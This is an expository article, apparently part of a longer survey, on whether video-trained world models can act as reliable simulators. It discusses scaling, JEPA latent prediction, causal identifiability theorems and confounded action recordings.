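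The errors may also make driving look safer than it is. Ordinary driving recordings contain very few collisions, so a model that falls back on the usual outcome could predict a near miss where there would be a crash, just as robot models predict a successful grasp where the real one would miss. To rule this out, a tester would need real outcomes from the same kind of rare event, which are the data the simulator was meant to replace.

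## Is wider data enough, or must a model learn causes?

Nobody can record the outcome of every rare event on a road, let alone everything that could happen anywhere, so a general simulator would have to be right about situations missing from its data. Researchers disagree about whether broad enough recordings can cover the world's variety, and whether a model can learn just by watching the world what would happen if somebody acted differently.

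### The case for more video

In 2024 OpenAI released the video generator Sora with a report that presented such models as world simulators. The Decoder wrote that OpenAI saw Sora as evidence that video models gain new abilities as they grow. In the sample videos, objects persisted while the camera panned, and reflections looked realistic. The investor newsletter Silicon Sands News, in *Right Once Drift Wrong* (2026), explains OpenAI's view by pointing out that language models had gained abilities nobody built in as they were scaled up, and that Sora had learned to keep 3D scenes roughly consistent without being told about objects or physics.

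Google says in its introduction to Project Genie that Genie 3's consistency enables "the simulation of any real-world scenario". Google DeepMind calls the ability to explore unlimited realistic environments a key step towards artificial general intelligence, though its Genie 4 page also lists complex interactions between several agents as an open research problem.

On this view, models fail where their training data has gaps, as Hansen and Wang concluded from their sampling experiment. Filling the gaps doesn't require recording every scene. If a scene has ten features and each can take ten values, there are ten billion possible scenes but only 100 values to learn. A model that recombines familiar values could handle nearly all of those scenes after training on a tiny share. The PHYRE results fit this, since models trained on more combinations of objects made fewer errors with new combinations.

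The counting argument works only if the features vary separately in the data and their values stay within the training range. Kang and colleagues' models did no better on faster balls when trained on more videos from the same range of speeds. Internet video covers a much wider range of speeds than those simulations did, but some events will always be too rare. If a model needs 100 examples of an event, a billion clips are enough for events that occur in one clip in ten million, and ten billion clips only extend this to one in a hundred million. More data would make failures less frequent but wouldn't eliminate them, which may be good enough for a game but not for certifying a car.

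Parker-Holder and Fruchter also say that users can "model counterfactuals" in Genie 3 by typing an event into a running world. If a user types that a tree falls across the road, the model can show a fallen tree, but that doesn't test whether the traffic then behaves as real traffic would.

### Predicting less than the whole picture

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who chairs the start-up AMI Labs, thinks that predicting pixels is the wrong task. Much of a video frame, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree, is unpredictable and irrelevant to deciding what to do next. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) summarise the argument as "pixel-perfect prediction wastes capacity".

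LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Let $o$ be the current frame, $a$ the action and $o'$ the next frame. An encoder $h$ turns frames into codes, and a predictor $f$ predicts the next code. A generative model also has a decoder $g$ that draws the next frame. The two losses are

$$L_{\text{latent}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(h(o),a) - h(o')\rVert, \qquad L_{\text{gen}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(f(h(o),a)) - o'\rVert.$$

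Most of the video models described so far also predict codes, but their tokenizers are trained to reproduce the picture, so the codes have to include details such as leaves, which a JEPA's encoder can leave out. Xia and colleagues' maze experiment gives this view some support, because their pixel-trained tokenizer assigned similar codes to two pink walls at opposite ends of the map.

In *Critiques of World Models*, Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025) reply that a model can minimise the latent loss without learning anything. The loss is zero if the encoder gives every frame the same code and the predictor always outputs that code. JEPAs therefore need an extra term in the loss to prevent this collapse, and Xing and colleagues consider such terms hard to tune and understand.

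They also prove, under certain assumptions, that $L_{\text{latent}} \le L_{\text{gen}} + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the error from decoding a code and encoding it again. A model can therefore have a low latent loss and still make mistakes that would show up in the picture. But a JEPA is meant to ignore some of those mistakes. The two sides disagree about whether the ignored mistakes involve unimportant details, such as leaves, or important ones, such as walls, and the inequality doesn't settle that.

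Roboticists have raised the same doubt. In *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?*, animajumdar points out that predictable features aren't necessarily useful. But animajumdar also acknowledges that features from DINO, an image encoder trained in a similar way, work very well for tasks such as estimating depth.

Tests of existing models have had mixed results. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied three models on simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. They gave each model a list of actions, had it predict the codes that would follow, and compared these with the codes of the real observations. None of the models solved the tasks by predicting the environment accurately. When one of them, TD-MPC2, was trained on 30 tasks, the accuracy of its predicted codes had no detectable correlation with the reward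 it earned.

A model can succeed despite bad predictions because its other parts have learned the task. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed those parts from TD-MPC2 and planned with its predictions alone, the versions trained on images did much worse at swinging up a pendulum or a pole. One recurring problem was estimating speed from images.

These results don't count against JEPAs in particular. Only one of the three models, LeWM, is a JEPA trained without rewards, and another, DreamerV3, learns by reconstructing images. The study includes no video generators.

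### What a JEPA can recover

Klindt and colleagues ask when a JEPA's code matches the real variables behind the pictures, such as the angles of a robot's joints. They study LeJEPA, which prevents collapse by pushing the codes towards a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The real variables are $z$ at one moment and $z'$ a moment later. The encoder receives only a picture of each, and training pulls the codes of the two pictures together.

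In the paper's main case, the variables are independent and Gaussian, and they change by

$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta, \qquad 0 < \rho < 1,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise. Klindt and colleagues prove that the best possible encoder then recovers $z$ exactly, apart from a rotation or reflection. Suppose a fraction $w_1$ of the variance of one number in the code comes from a linear function of $z$, a fraction $w_2$ from a quadratic one, and so on. The correlation between the two moments is

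$$w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \dots \le \rho.$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, a purely linear feature has a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring moments, and a purely quadratic one has a correlation of 0.81. Any distortion makes the codes of neighbouring moments less alike, so training removes it.

A second theorem covers worlds in which the variables are independent, keep the same distribution over time, and change by a deterministic step plus random noise. Among these, only worlds with Gaussian variables guarantee linear recovery. For other distributions, the theory still gives recovery up to a monotonic distortion, like a ruler with unevenly spaced marks. The theorem also concerns only one training objective, so it sets no limit on video generators. Silicon Sands News therefore overstates the result when it calls it a hard ceiling that scale can't lift.

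The experiments suggest that the choice of recordings matters a lot. Klindt and colleagues trained encoders on images of a two-jointed arm. When the joint angles were drawn from a Gaussian, the match between the encoder's output (the code) and the angles reached an $R^2$ of 0.95. When the recordings showed an agent pursuing goals, the angles never explained more than half of the variation in the code. That figure understates how well the code captured the angles, because in the best of those runs a linear readout still recovered the two angles with $R^2$ of 0.80 and 0.78. The goal-directed recordings also broke several assumptions, so the drop can't be attributed to the non-Gaussian distribution alone.

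A more basic limitation is that the theorem doesn't cover unfamiliar places. A Gaussian gives every value some probability, so with unlimited data no state is outside the training range. The theorem also doesn't cover the effects of actions. Klindt and colleagues write that a model must still learn these, and *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) starts from this gap.

### Mixed representations

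Xing and colleagues reject both pure video generation and LeCun's programme. They don't count video generators such as Sora as world models, because they produce one fixed course of events and can't show what would follow from a different action. LeCun argues that a four-year-old has taken in more bytes through the eyes than a language model gets from text. Xing and colleagues reply that video is highly redundant, while language records things no camera can show, such as motives and past engineering failures.

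One proposed world model would work at several levels. Continuous codes would hold fine detail, such as whether a climber's foothold is secure. Discrete tokens, including ordinary words, would hold facts such as "I am safely anchored", and a language model would reason over them. The system would still learn by predicting real observations, to keep its internal states tied to the world. The idea is that a model should learn from pixels without having to reason in them. *PAN* (2025) describes a system built on this plan, with one part for abstract causal dynamics and another for visual detail.

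Their theory gives this design only limited support. They prove that a long enough sequence of discrete tokens can distinguish any two inputs that differ by more than a chosen amount. Lengthening the sequence is efficient, since doubling its length squares the number of possible codes. But the proof only covers what tokens could represent, and training might still produce tokens that don't separate causes from effects.

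Some researchers build in more explicit structure by giving a model a graph of what affects what. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026), such a graph had no direct effect when models trained on the same data could observe everything, but it helped when they could see only part of the environment or when the layout changed. A world model faces those conditions in a new building, so the result is encouraging. However, the models were given the correct graph, and nobody has one for an arbitrary photograph.

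### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a theorem that seems to support the view that a model must learn causes. A causal model contains a graph of which variables directly affect which, along with the probabilities, so it can predict the results of an intervention, a change forced from outside. For example, a barometer reading predicts rain, but a causal model can also predict that moving the needle by hand won't cause any.

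The theorem concerns an agent that learns how its environment has changed and must then make a good decision without retraining. Its regret, $\delta$, is how far its expected reward falls short of the best possible. If the regret is zero for a large enough set of changes, the causal model of everything that affects the agent's reward can be reconstructed from its decisions alone. If the regret is small but nonzero, the reconstruction is approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to $\delta$, and it may miss weak causal links.

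A simple example shows how decisions can reveal a cause. Suppose a robot earns one point for correctly guessing whether a door is open, and pressing a button opens the door with an unknown probability $p$. A tester tells the robot that someone will press the button with probability $q$ and will otherwise lock the door. The door is then open with probability $qp$, so a perfect robot switches its guess from "closed" to "open" when $qp$ passes 0.5. If it switches at $q = 0.625$, then $p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8$. A robot with regret of up to 0.1 could switch anywhere between $qp = 0.45$ and $0.55$, so if it switched at the same $q$, the tester would know only that $p$ is between 0.72 and 0.88.

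The theorem depends on demanding assumptions. The agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, and with random mixtures of them. The best decision has to depend on the environment, each variable must have a finite number of values, and a few finely tuned cases are excluded. The agent's decision also can't affect the environment, so the theorem doesn't cover a robot moving through a maze. Richens and Everitt expect that they could drop this last condition. According to Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, a follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), argues that any sufficiently general goal-directed agent must have learned a world model.

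Video prediction might still produce a causal model. The theorem shows what an agent must have learned if it adapts well, whatever its training or design. If a system trained on video adapted that well, its decisions would contain a causal model too. The theorem doesn't require a separate module or an explicit graph, so it gives no reason to prefer Xing and colleagues' design over a plain video generator.

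Richens and Everitt point out that training can't produce an agent that generalises robustly if the data are compatible with several causal models. They also cite an earlier theorem that observations without interventions are almost never enough to determine all the causal relations.

### When recordings don't determine what an action does

Suppose a guard stands behind a door half the time and always opens it when he is there. The player can hear the guard, but the recording has no sound. One key does nothing, but the player presses it 90% of the time when the guard is there and 10% of the time otherwise.

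In the recordings, the door opens after 90% of key presses and 10% of moments without a key press. A world model that fits them perfectly will therefore open the door for 90% of users who press the key. In the real game, the door would open half the time for a user who presses at random. More recordings of the same player would only reinforce this error.

With $u$ for the hidden cause (here, the guard), the two probabilities are

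$$p(o' \mid o, a) = \sum_u p(o' \mid o,a,u)\,p(u \mid o,a), \qquad p(o' \mid o, \text{do}(a)) = \sum_u p(o' \mid o,a,u)\,p(u \mid o).$$

The notation $\text{do}(a)$ means that someone sets the action from outside. Training on recordings teaches the model the first probability, but a simulator needs the second. The two are equal if the recorded player's choice carries no information about $u$ beyond what the model can observe.

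The recordings in this example have enough coverage, because they include many presses and many waits at the same door. Coverage would be a problem if the player only ever pressed the key when the guard was there. Even a recording with sound would then not show whether the key opens the door when the guard is away. According to the survey *World Models*, several models can explain the same data perfectly and still make different predictions about what would have happened otherwise.

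*Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves a related result about agents that plan with a world model. Even unlimited recordings of an agent may not show how much of its shortfall comes from the world model and how much from the planner. The model can be exact about every action the agent takes, leaving uncertainty only about actions the agent never tries. Trying those actions can supply the missing information.

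Recordings can sometimes be enough for a model to learn what actions cause. A video game player mostly sees the same screen as the model, so few causes are hidden, which may be partly why game controls are fairly easy to learn. A driver, however, also responds to sirens and mirrors that a front camera doesn't record. Random play, like the *Minecraft* recordings behind GameFactory, avoids this problem for the actions it includes, because nothing hidden influences which key is pressed. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) argues that claims about what data can determine should specify which component they concern and what it will be used for. The same recordings might be enough to determine how a camera turns but not how a driver reacts to being cut off.

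Supporters of scale can accept all of this and add random or deliberately varied actions to their data. Internet video also contains many accidental experiments, in which people drop, push and break things for reasons unrelated to what happens next. It isn't yet clear whether these sources, plus a modest amount of data with recorded actions, are enough to determine the effects of most actions that users will try. Researchers can check this for tabletop robots by trying the actions. They can't make cars swerve at random on a motorway, so traffic simulators will depend much more on assumptions about why drivers acted as they did.
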